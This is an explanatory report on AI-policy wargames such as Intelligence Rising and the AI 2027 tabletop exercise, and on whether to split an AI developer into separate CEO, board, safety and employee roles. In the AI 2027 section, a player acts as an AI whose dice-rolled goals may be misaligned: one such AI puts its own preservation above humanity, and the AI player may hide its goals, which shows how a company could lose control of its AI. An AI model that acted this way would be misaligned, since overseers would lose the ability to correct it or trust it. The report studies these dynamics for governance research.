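# Splitting an AI developer into CEO, board, safety team and employees in wargames and tabletop exercises

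## What it means to split an AI developer into roles

A wargame is a simulation of conflict or competition in which the players' decisions change what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a wargame played mostly by talking, in which people take the parts of decision-makers and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. Some of these exercises are about advanced AI. One of them, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in July 2017 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). Players in these AI exercises usually represent governments and AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. Every designer therefore has to decide whether a developer is one player or several players, whose characters work for the same company but want different things, such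 as a chief executive, a board member, the head of the safety team and someone who speaks for the staff.

An invented case shows the difference. A company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A competitor will probably release something similar within a month. The company can release the model now, release it only to a few vetted customers, or wait.

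Suppose one player plays the whole company. She reads a page with the test results, the cash position and the rumour about the competitor, thinks for five minutes, and announces a release to vetted customers with extra monitoring. The facilitator, who runs the exercise and describes what happens in the game world, tells her how it went. Any doubts that others at the company might have had are considered only if she thinks of them herself.

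Now suppose four players represent the company. The chief executive knows about the competitor and about an investor who wants revenue this quarter. The safety lead knows that one test in twenty went badly and that nobody has worked out why. The board member knows what the chief executive chooses to report, and the employee representative knows that thirty engineers have drafted an open letter. The chief executive can order the release. The safety lead can withhold her signature, if the company's rules require one, and can report the bad test to the board member. The board member can dismiss the chief executive, but first has to learn of a reason to do so. The employee representative has no veto, but she can publish the letter. The company may still end up with the same limited release, or it may end up with an outcome none of the four wanted, such as a late release, a resignation and a leaked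 test report.

The two versions differ in who knows what, who can act and who can refuse. Adding players is not enough to split a developer, because four people who read the same page and must hand in one agreed action still act as one company player. It is therefore more useful to count seats than players. A seat is a role with its own goals, information and powers, whether one person holds it or several. A single-team developer has one seat and commits to actions as a unit, while a split developer has two or more seats that can disagree and act separately. The board, the safety team and the employees are internal groups, meaning parts of the company with their own interests, and they exist in the scenario whether or not anyone plays them.

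There is some evidence that playing a role predicts people's decisions better than imagining being in their position. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting how conflicts end. Both experts and novices forecast badly when told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Groups that took the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the decisions the real parties had made. This supports assigning separate players to the CEO, board, safety team and employees, but only to the extent that the people inside the company really are in conflict.

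### How a tabletop exercise runs

Play starts with a briefing. In the early, unstructured games that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to flesh out the role. At other times, the facilitator listed the available roles and left the players to read up on them. More structured exercises use a role sheet, a written briefing on who the player is, what they want and what they can do.

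The players then negotiate and declare their actions, some publicly and some privately to the facilitator. Private actions matter more once a company has several seats, because a safety lead can write to a regulator without the chief executive knowing. The next step is adjudication, which is deciding what each action achieves. In those early games the facilitator decided this, sometimes with a random number generator, and reported the results in a "world update" that opened the next turn. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years.

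Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two other ways to adjudicate. A white cell is one or more people whose explicit role is to adjudicate, which helps when players might doubt the facilitator's rulings. A matrix game uses a matrix to structure rulings, for instance by weighing the resources each side has put behind an action. Adjudication takes time. A decision game, where participants answer questions about a single prompt, needs only an hour or two and often no adjudication, while a full-scale wargame can last a week and take months to prepare. A tabletop exercise falls between them and lasts a few hours, so each added role leaves less time for the others.

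The debrief comes straight after play. The facilitator reveals whatever the players could not see. The players judge how well their roles did against their goals and record any rulings they disagree with. In the release case, the chief executive learns about the bad test during the debrief if the safety lead never told her.

Whether splitting the developer into roles is worthwhile depends partly on the exercise's purpose. A teaching exercise succeeds if participants leave with a better grasp of the problem, while an analytical exercise has to produce usable data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who class Intelligence Rising mainly as a teaching exercise, summarise Ellie Bartels's scheme of four kinds of analytical game. System exploration games are used to draw out how experts think a problem works, innovation games to look for new options, and evaluation games to judge players' actions against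 a standard. Alternative conditions games vary the circumstances of a decision to compare what players do.

An alternative conditions game could test whether splitting the developer into roles changes the result. Organizers would run the same release decision several times with one company seat and several times with four, keeping the scenario, the facilitator and the players' level of experience as constant as possible. Without that comparison, a boardroom fight shows only that the fight was possible under those role sheets. A teacher can give the safety lead an alarming secret because it makes for a good lesson, but an analyst who does so has to ask whether the secret produced the result.

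### Allison's three models

The choice between treating an organization as one player or several comes from the study of governments. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that people usually explain a nation's actions as if a single reasoning person had taken them, and he offered two alternative kinds of explanation. His case study was the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy, advised by an improvised group called the ExCom, chose a naval blockade over an air strike.

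Allison called the usual explanation the rational policy model; later writers call it the rational actor model. In this model, the nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what follows from each option. An analyst explains the blockade by finding the goal that makes it a sensible choice.

The organisational process model explains what governments do by the standard procedures of large organisations. Leaders choose among the options those procedures produce. Kennedy wanted to know whether a "surgical" strike could destroy only the missiles. The Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, planned a much larger bombardment, and would promise no more than ninety percent effectiveness for a small strike. According to Allison, this effectively ruled out a surgical strike. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts established that the missiles, though classed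 as mobile, took six days to move.

The bureaucratic politics model is the one that resembles a split developer. In this model, the people at the top are separate players who share power and bargain, and the government may end up doing something that none of them intended. Position shapes opinion, hence the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit". In the dispute over the B-36 bomber, for example, an admiral told Congress that it was a bad gamble with national security, while the Secretary of the Air Force praised what it could do. For Allison, a player's power combines formal advantages, the skill and will to use them, and what the other players believe about both. A role sheet can assign the formal advantages, but the rest depends on the people playing.

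Allison illustrated the three with a chess game watched on a screen that doesn't show who moves the pieces. Most observers would assume that one player is following a plan. Other patterns of moves might suggest a loose alliance of departments, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with different aims who bargain over every move.

In a game about an AI company, the single player corresponds to the rational policy model and the four seats correspond to the bureaucratic politics model. The organisational process model has no obvious player. If safety testing takes three weeks and the release is due in two, nobody needs to argue for the delay, so the game needs a rule to represent it rather than a fifth player.

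In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner made the best-known objection to the bargaining model, that it hides how much power the president has. The president picks most of the other players, decides who gets to speak to him, and can dismiss those who disagree for too long, so their preferences are not independent of his. Officials also don't reliably take the positions their jobs would predict. In the missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense was far less warlike than the military, and two of the most important ExCom members, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president and not to any part of the bureaucracy. Krasner also doubted that the Air Force's estimate decided the choice of a blockade, since President Kennedy had other reasons to prefer one, including his reluctance to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor.

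The same objection applies to an AI developer. A chief executive usually hires the safety lead, decides which meetings she attends and can fire her. Giving the four roles equal standing would turn this hierarchy into a committee, and the resulting stalemates would come from the game's design.

Allison's paper already contained part of a reply, since it allows that players bring "baggage" to their positions: personality, commitments, old debts. With that allowance the description holds, but it predicts little, because almost any stance then fits. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis, *Essence of Decision*, did not clear up all the conceptual problems of the original.

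Two other critics, Bendor and Hammond (1992), give a better reply in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They agree that a president often has no need to bargain with people he appointed, but they argue that subordinates can gain leverage from support outside the organisation or from information. To use authority, a chief must notice a problem, decide what to do about it and get the decision carried out, and subordinates may know more at each of these steps. The safety lead controls whether the chief executive hears about the bad test, and the engineers control whether the promised monitoring works. The employee representative can seek outside support by going to the newspapers. Bendor and Hammond point out that much of this influence would never look like bargaining, because a subordinate who opens a negotiation alerts the chief that there is something to know.

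Krasner found Allison more convincing on how decisions get carried out than on how leaders reach them. Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, and Allison inferred, somewhat speculatively, from where one ship was boarded that the Navy had not moved it. So the case for splitting a developer into roles is stronger where the chief executive depends on others for information or to carry out her decisions than where she can simply decide. The board differs from the other roles because it may be able to remove her, as OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023.

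Bendor and Hammond also distinguish decision-makers who have conflicting goals from those who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Designers can easily confuse the two cases, which play out differently. A safety lead who wants the company to succeed but thinks the release will ruin it can be persuaded by a better test result. If the safety lead's assigned goal is to prevent the release, the other players will have to offer a concession, overrule the safety lead or fire them. The assigned role can also affect players' judgment. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to act out.

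### Five ways to represent an internal group

Giving a group its own seat is the most direct way to include it in an exercise, but it takes the most resources. Four other methods take fewer. The table shows all five applied to the safety team in the release case.

| Form | What it consists of | The safety team in the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Own seat | A role with its own goals, information and powers | The safety lead refuses to sign and goes to the board |
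| Person inside a shared team | A player with the title, in a team that hands in one set of actions | The safety lead argues against release, then the team submits one decision |
| Line in a role sheet | A sentence in another player's briefing | The chief executive reads that her safety team is uneasy |
| Internal check | A rule or dice roll in place of opposition that no player represents | Before a release the company rolls a die; on a 1 or 2, the safety team delays it by a turn |
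| Facilitator's judgement | The facilitator decides on the spot how the group reacts | The facilitator announces that two safety researchers have resigned |

Giving a player their own seat is easy to confuse with giving them a job title on a shared team. A player with their own seat can submit an action the rest of the company opposes, whereas a dissenter on a shared team can only try to persuade the others. That argument may still be the most instructive part of the exercise. Intelligence Rising has used both arrangements. Its 2020 design listed a chief executive and a head of AI lab as separate roles in each company, and later games used company teams, most often of two or three people.

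Adding a line about internal opposition to the chief executive's role sheet takes almost no effort, but it does little to ensure that the opposition affects the game. The player may weigh it when making decisions or forget it by the second turn.

No one can forget to apply an internal check, and it suits the routines in Allison's organisational process model, such as a testing period that no one may skip. However, the designer has to set a number for the check and needs some basis for it. Bendor and Hammond give a reason to think that organisations can help as well as obstruct. If *n* teams work independently and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three reviewers who each catch a flaw half the time would together catch it 87.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty test, the figure falls back towards one half. Not every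 dice roll is an internal check. In the 2020 Intelligence Rising design, dice decided whether research succeeded, which represents technical luck rather than objections from inside the company.

The facilitator decides whatever the designer's rules don't cover, including how to respond to actions the designer didn't foresee, and different facilitators may decide differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report small variations between their own facilitators, for example over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced system turned out to be. Whether the safety team walks out is the same sort of ruling. If it walks out in one game and not in another, the cause may be the players' conduct or the facilitator's opinion of safety teams, and readers of the record can't tell which unless the facilitator wrote down the reasons.

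One exercise can use several of these forms at once. A player may act as the chief executive, the board may be only a line in that player's role sheet, and employees may appear only if the facilitator thinks to include them. The label "split" or "single-team" then describes the company as a whole, so each internal group still needs its own entry.

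## Intelligence Rising: two company roles, then one company team

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as a role-play with no fixed roles, played by three people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. One of them was Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game, the session did not end well. Avin later developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

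### From free choice of roles to eight fixed ones

Until the middle of 2019, players chose their own roles and could attempt any action. Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events by the time they published their design, with between 3 and 70 people at each. Some players were presidents or generals, some ran robotics or health companies, and others represented universities, advocacy groups or the United Nations. The designers asked players to pursue their role's goals within realistic limits, but to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. A company could have as many roles as the group wanted. However, each game had different roles and a different story, so the designers found it hard to see patterns across games.

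In September 2019 they spent five days turning the role-play into a structured game with eight roles. The United States had a president and a secretary of defense, and China had a president and a minister of national defence. Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI lab. Every organisation and every character had its own sheet. No one played a board member, a safety lead or an employee representative. Avin and colleagues wanted to explore, among other questions, how a company balances risky basic research against products that make money sooner. The company roles suited this question because a chief executive and a head of research can easily disagree about it.

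It is less clear how far a company's chief executive and lab head could act separately. The game measured research capacity in units of "talent", which belonged to the company as a whole. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, looking back on the same version, describe four teams that each committed to their actions. Neither account covers whose decision stood when the two roles disagreed, so the two characters in each company may have shared a single set of actions. That would be a weaker split than in the release case's four-seat company, where the safety lead could go to the board on her own.

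Avin and colleagues had played only a few games with this version when they wrote about it, and they report impressions without counts. Players seemed to understand the political roles better than the company roles. Many had at least some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but not of what a technology company's chief executive or the head of its AI lab wants and can do. A good facilitator could supply the basics during play, though everyone got more out of the game if the players already knew them. Splitting the company into more roles makes this problem worse, since even fewer players will know what a company director or a head of safety can do. They will probably rely on the role sheet or on a stereotype. Any conflict they then have with the chief executive may reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the sheet more than how AI companies work.

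The other impression was about alliances, which Avin and colleagues saw hold between governments, between companies, between a government and a company from the same country, and between "sub-roles" such as the heads of AI labs. Only Alphabet and Tencent had lab heads, so a coalition of lab heads joined people from two competing companies. This is the clearest example of something the two-role version produced that a team version would struggle to produce, because a company team has no separate lab head who could make a pact with a counterpart at another company. Avin and colleagues don't describe a particular game, so we can't tell what the lab heads agreed on, whether their chief executives knew about it, or whether it changed the outcome.

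### One turn in the team version

The designers revised the game in February 2020 and again that spring, when the pandemic forced them to play online. After these changes, a session outside a conference usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, and a company from each country, though some games used a different mix of companies. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's briefing for players, assigns each team an actor such as Alphabet and lists no separate roles within the team.

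A round takes about half an hour. The Alphabet players first withdraw to their "headquarters" to discuss the state of the world, for ten minutes in the opening round. They must choose two policy actions, at least one of them public, and decide where to put all their AI researchers. A policy action can be almost anything, from lobbying a government to hacking a competitor. The limit of two actions creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an attention economy, since no team can deal with every problem at once. Teams may negotiate with each other beforehand, but each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

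The facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, which affect what its actions achieve. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds one time in three, and three dice produce at least one success about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). The facilitator tells everyone the public results, tells the teams concerned about the secret ones, and adjusts the scores. One score, for global stability, starts at 7 out of 10. A game has four to six rounds.

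A team wins by holding a three-point lead in one of its four scores for a full turn, or by safely developing radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game. This AI can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops this AI without sufficient safety measures.

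These rules make the company a single actor. A member of the Alphabet team who thinks the research is moving too fast can argue until time runs out, but she has no action of her own. If the team uses a policy action on her concerns, it uses up half its policy actions for the turn. Disagreement within a team still has some effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that teammates who debated face to face often came up with more creative actions than players on video calls.

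Employees are mostly a resource in the game. Companies recruit researchers and poach them from each other, and in one example the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies to reveal research secrets. Another team can spend an action on getting staff to leave a company or betray it, but only the facilitator can decide that staff publish an open letter or refuse to work on a project.

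### How current versions represent a company

CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, and two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. It describes the company players as chief executives and their executive teams. That wording leaves open whether anyone on the executive team has a power the chief executive can't override.

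The board game treats each company as a single team. In 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* described a typical session as having four teams, with companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek alongside the governments. If more people turn up, the organisers can add Google or another technology company. The extra players then form another competitor, although they could equally have played the board of a company already in the game. This suits a game about races between companies and states, but it adds no detail about how each company works internally.

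Limited time is another reason to use teams. A full session lasts four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that his group's attempts at a shorter version had not worked. If the designers gave each company several seats, they would have to fit more private conversations and rulings into the same amount of time.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a significant change, but they don't describe how players represent a company in the games that use it, and they excluded those games from their study. The results below therefore come from the earlier team version.

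### The study of 43 games

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran all of them, sometimes together. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, but facilitators completed the form for only 17 games (40%). For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

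The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, did not facilitate any of the games. He gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games as a reminder. They then separately wrote down what they thought decision-makers should know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Finally, Saeri led a session in which they sorted these notes into clusters. The results therefore rest on three people's memories. Nobody counted events from transcripts, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues write "most games" or "quite a few games" instead of giving numbers.

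All three facilitators also designed the game, and they acknowledge they may have pushed its stories in particular directions. They compared notes throughout the four years, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The record is probably weakest on what happened inside companies. The themes they mention from the form are agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers, which usually take place between teams, so an argument within the Alphabet team could easily have gone unrecorded.

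The players were also unusual. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and at least 14 other games included a few such people. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and four games were for AI companies. The players were therefore better informed than the general public, but their play is weak evidence of how directors or chief executives would act.

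### How company teams behaved

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that company teams spent a good deal of time telling their own government and the other country's how much safety mattered, but often gave it low priority internally, mainly in how they assigned their researchers. Teams aiming for radically transformative AI put most of their research into making systems more capable, sometimes in secret. As they got close, they rushed to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In one example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty against advancing capabilities until all the safety research is complete, but secretly continues to advance them.

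Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this behaviour hypocritical. It shows that when two or three people control both a company's public message and its research, they can let the research depart from the message during a race. It doesn't show that the company ignored its safety team, because nobody was playing one. A safety lead with her own share of the researchers might have held the company to its promises, or the chief executive might have taken those researchers away from her. Secrecy was also easier than it would be if players held separate roles within the company. Other teams could uncover a hidden project by hacking or bribery, but the company's own players shared its chance of winning and had little reason to expose the project.

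Although there was no safety seat, at least one actor argued for safety in almost every game, sometimes starting only halfway through. The facilitators suspect that this advocacy sometimes reflected a player's own opinions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. They think these advocates often steered games towards safer deployment, though not reliably.

Autonomous weapons provide the clearest evidence of disagreement inside a company team. The US government often asked a technology company to develop them because the company had more research capacity. The company's players discussed the request and sometimes refused. In quite a few other games they agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policy, and they often did the work in secret. A developer played by a single team can therefore have a real internal argument that ends in refusal. Unlike an employee with her own seat, though,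 a player who opposed the weapons and was overruled could not resign publicly or tell the other teams as part of the game.

Players on separate teams didn't always act separately either. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company, Tencent or Baidu, as different teams, but their players, without being told to, spent most of their turns around the same table and planned their actions together. US companies usually sided with their government but often wanted something in return, and they acted behind its back much more often than the Chinese company did.

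Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily Chinese companies support the state, but it may partly reflect the players' beliefs about China. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones. In either case, the players in the two roles acted together because they saw no conflict between their roles. The same could happen inside a split developer. If the safety lead and the chief executive both think their job is to win, they will write one plan together.

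Teams could also change the organisations during play. In some games the Chinese government nationalised Tencent. US companies formed joint safety bodies or entered partnerships with their government, and in those partnerships they often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced system. In one example, the US government takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division, and the facilitator then has to decide who controls the new organisation.

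### The Congress check and the actors who changed little

The game's internal checks described in the study apply to governments. If the US government team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator can demand an extra "internal stability" roll, which represents opposition in Congress. The plan can fail on this roll even if every other team supports it. The facilitator can also set the government's soft power against the company's to represent a legal challenge. The company's players can speak for themselves, but Congress is represented only by dice. Every two turns, the facilitator also rolls to decide who wins the US presidency, after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

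These checks force the president's players to consider people who aren't in the room, but they also affect the study's findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the acceptability of complete nationalisation in China, but not in the West, as a recurring trend. Since the US team faced extra rolls, the trend partly repeats an assumption the designers built into the rules. The assumption may well be right, but the games are poor evidence for it. A roll for opposition on a company's board would raise the same problem. If the designers made the roll difficult and companies then released fewer systems, the result would mostly reflect the difficulty the designers had chosen.

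The study describes no such roll for a company's board, safety staff or employees. That absence may not explain why the facilitators found company teams less responsible than either government, especially towards the end of the game. The Chinese government teams could nationalise companies more easily and faced no elections, yet they tended to make safety research a priority, so their caution came from something other than opposition inside their own government.

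During the free-form years, the designers tried additional teams and found that some had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much. These teams had neither the capacity for advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it directly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use this finding to defend a game with very few actors, but they add that other stakeholders matter and that a full-scale wargame with many more of them would probably be worthwhile.

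This evidence is thin, since it concerns whole organisations in unstructured games and comes without numbers. Applied to the inside of a company, it suggests that a role matters only if it comes with control over research or over the people who direct it. A head of AI lab who allocates the researchers would have that control, and so would a board that can dismiss the chief executive. A safety lead who can only give advice probably wouldn't, and neither would an employee representative, unless the rules let staff stop work. However, the added teams may have changed little because the facilitators didn't expect them to. In a free-form game, the facilitator decides how much a protest or a leaked document achieves.

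The facilitators' conclusions give some support to looking inside companies. After years of running the game, they are convinced that information and lobbying are not enough to change how powerful actors behave. They now think finding the main influences on those actors may be the most important task. A company's directors and engineers are plausibly among those influences, but the team version has no direct way to show their influence.

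Gruetzemacher and colleagues do acknowledge other gaps in how the game represents companies. It focuses on big firms, while start-ups, which they credit with the most innovative AI, appear only as sudden events. They also say that Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI is hard to model. They had included Microsoft largely because it invested in OpenAI in 2019, implicitly assuming that the partnership would last. The Microsoft team therefore partly represented OpenAI as well, although the two companies' interests could diverge and the game had no separate role for OpenAI.

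### Why no team delayed deployment

At the end of the games in the study, no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice "in almost all games".

There could still have been a small chance of a delay in each game, even though none occurred in 43 games. Suppose that every game offered the choice once, that the games were independent, and that each had the same probability *p* of a delay. The chance of seeing no delays is then (1 − *p*)⁴³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.7%, or one game in fifteen. This is the 95% upper bound on the delay rate. The usual shortcut, three divided by the number of games, gives nearly the same answer (3/43, or 7%).

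The real bound is uncertain because nobody has published the number of games in which a team faced the choice. Some games ended before anyone reached the final technology, for example because one team had gained a decisive lead in cyber power. In others, several teams reached it on the last turn, so one game may have contained several decisions. If there were 30 independent decisions, the bound would be 9.5%. If only the 17 games with forms counted, and all of them offered the choice, it would be about 16%. The same three people also ran the games for overlapping circles of players, so the 43 games provide less information than 43 independent experiments would. Even an exact bound would apply only to this game with players like these.

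The result also covers only systems that players were ready to deploy, which they never held back over safety fears. Players did sometimes pause development earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write elsewhere that pausing before anyone reached AGI or CAIS often led to better outcomes, although they find such caution perhaps less realistic.

The victory conditions are a likely cause. In an invented example, a company's system has a 60% chance of being safe today and would have a 90% chance after another turn of work, but there is a probability *r* that a competitor finishes first during that turn and ends the game. If the players care only about winning, deploying now gives them a 60% chance and waiting gives them 0.9 × (1 − *r*), so waiting is better only if *r* is below one third. Now suppose that the players mainly want the world to survive and don't mind who wins, and that the competitor's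 system also has a 60% chance of being safe. Waiting then gives the world a 0.9 × (1 − *r*) + 0.6 × *r* chance of surviving, which is more than 60% for any *r* below 1, so the players' goal can change whether the company should wait.

The end of the game raises *r*. Teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, so a company that waited could not win later unless the facilitator narrated another turn. Delay also gave competitors time to steal the research or attack, as runners-up did in quite a few games. Waiting rarely removed the risk altogether. Even after years of verified cooperation, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide whether the system was safe.

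The weapons negotiations fit this explanation. Company teams sometimes refused to build autonomous weapons. They could later recover the money or goodwill they lost by refusing, but a delay at the end could lose them the game.

But the designers saw a similar drive before they had formalised the victory conditions. Avin and colleagues reported that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the research capacity they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved risky. This suggests that removing the victory conditions would not by itself make players patient. It doesn't settle the matter, because continuing research is not the same as deploying a dangerous system.

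The players' backgrounds may be part of the explanation. Many of them already worried about AI safety, which should have made them more willing to wait than most people. But the organisers had asked them to act as AI companies would, and someone who believes those companies are reckless may play one recklessly for that reason. Players also knew that nobody would be harmed, and after four hours of building up to a single roll of the dice, a group may want to see what happens.

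The last possible factor is the single-team design. The facilitator put the choice to the deploying team as a whole, and no member had a veto, a separate goal or anyone else to report to. A player with doubts had to persuade one or two teammates who were about to win. A safety lead whose signature the company needed could plausibly have delayed the release, but her teammates could just as plausibly have overruled her, given how close a competitor usually was. The eight-role version doesn't show which is more likely, because neither the chief executive nor the head of AI lab had the job of stopping a release. All 43 games used company teams, so the study has no split developer to compare them with. The victory conditions and the timing of the final turn are enough to explain the result, but a lack of internal opposition may have contributed to it.

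## The AI 2027 tabletop exercise

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems become better at AI research than the best human researchers and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The group also runs a tabletop exercise that starts from this forecast but lets the players decide how it ends. Unlike Intelligence Rising, the exercise has a player act as the AI.

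### Who plays the developer

*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a post by the organisers that seems to date from mid-2025, describes the roles only briefly, giving "POTUS, China, or the frontier AI company CEO" as examples. POTUS is the president of the United States, and a frontier AI company is one that builds the most advanced systems. A reader asked under the post for a write-up of the mechanics, but apparently didn't get one.

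People who have played or adapted the exercise mention other roles. The AI researcher Steven Adler (2025) wrote in *Clear-Eyed AI* about an afternoon he spent playing the AI. Sentient Futures, a group that works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in September 2025 and describes that version in *AGI animals wargame*. Another participant wrote about a run called "Optimal China". The table lists the roles each account mentions.

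| Source of the roles | Roles mentioned | How the developer appears |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' examples | US president, China, company CEO | As its CEO |
| Adler's session | US president, chief of staff, AI safety ecosystem, the AI | Not described |
| "Optimal China" run | China, frontier labs, safety community, Europe, the AI | As a lab |
| Sentient Futures' adaptation | Governments, frontier labs, farming and alternative-protein companies, animal advocates, funders, media | As a lab |

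Nobody mentions a seat for a board member, a company's head of safety or its employees. These lists are all incomplete, so some runs may have had such seats. The organisers also encourage people to write their own variants, so the cast probably varies. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the leading developer ever has more than one human seat.

Even the CEO's seat could represent either a person or the whole company. If the CEO player decides everything the company does, the developer has only one seat. The title could still change how someone plays, because a CEO can lose her job or use the company for her own ends, while someone playing "the lab" has no interests separate from the company's.

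### Dice, rounds and a player for the AI

About a dozen people sat around a conference table in Adler's session, with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Each played a character with some influence over AI, and drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security to pursue that character's goals. A round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, whereas a turn in the early versions of Intelligence Rising covered one or two years. The AI's abilities rose at the pace of the written forecast. Adler doesn't mention whether a company could choose to slow that pace, which would matter a great deal to a safety lead whose main power is to delay.

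Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The organisers assume that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values. Adler rolled a character that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. In the "Optimal China" run, the AI player drew from a range of goals, including aligned, misaligned and mixed ones.

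In the AI 2027 exercise, a dice roll at the start determines the AI player's goals. The player can then act on those goals for the rest of the session, for example by hiding them. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator typically rolled dice at the end to decide whether an advanced system was safe.

This arrangement already splits the developer in one respect, because one person plays the CEO and another plays the company's most capable AI system, which has its own goals, information and powers. Over the session the AI gets better at many tasks, including training even more powerful systems, so more of what the company can do depends on a player other than the CEO. This gives the AI the kind of leverage over the CEO that Bendor and Hammond described for well-informed subordinates. The exercise can therefore show a company losing control of its AI even when the people inside the company don't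 disagree. It can show whether a safety lead or a board would have caught the problem earlier only if someone plays them.

If 12 players divide a 30-minute round equally, each gets two and a half minutes. Adding a board member, a safety lead and an employee representative reduces that to two minutes. Players may lose less than this because they can hold several conversations at once, but a lone facilitator has to resolve actions one at a time.

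The dice also make it harder to learn how splitting the company affects play, especially from a single game like Adler's, in which the roll made the AI misaligned. Suppose organisers run one game with a single company seat and another with four, and the AI has a 50% chance of getting misaligned goals in each. There is then a 50% chance that the AI is aligned in one game and misaligned in the other, and that difference could easily matter more than the extra seats. To isolate the effect of the split, the organisers would have to fix the AI's goals in advance or run enough games for the draws to even out.

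### One seat for the whole safety ecosystem

The man on Adler's left played what Adler calls "the AI safety ecosystem, but embodied in a single person". Adler doesn't define the ecosystem. The phrase can cover research institutes, charities and campaigners, as well as safety teams inside AI companies. If the role included those teams, it combined people in very different positions.

In the release case from the start of the report, the safety lead has seen the bad test, but she owes her employer confidentiality and relies on the chief executive for staff and computers. A campaigner outside the company can call a journalist at any time but hasn't seen the test. Someone playing both roles knows about the test and is free to publicise it, so the safety lead no longer has to make her hardest decision, whether to break confidence, unless the facilitator insists on it.

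The chief executive's power to fire people also matters much less, because she can't fire the whole ecosystem. If she shuts out her safety team, its player carries on as the campaigners and may even have more to do. If an employee representative or safety lead were a separate role, its player would have to weigh each objection against the risk of losing all access to the company, and that risk probably stops people from raising many real objections.

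A combined seat also hides disagreements among people who care about safety. Some would accept a modest promise from a company to keep their influence over it, while others would denounce the promise in public. When one player represents them all, the chief executive can settle with everyone in a single conversation. With separate players, if she offered the safety team more computing power to drop its objection to the release, the safety lead might accept, but the deal would not bind an outside campaigner, who might attack the safety lead for taking it.

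There is a reasonable case for the combined role. A session with a dozen seats can't include every organisation, and the designers of Intelligence Rising found that the additional teams they tried tended to have few actions and little effect. A player who can speak to the company, the president and the press will have enough to do throughout the session, while a safety lead who can only advise the CEO may not. Combining the roles also does little harm if insiders and outsiders have the same goals and already share information.

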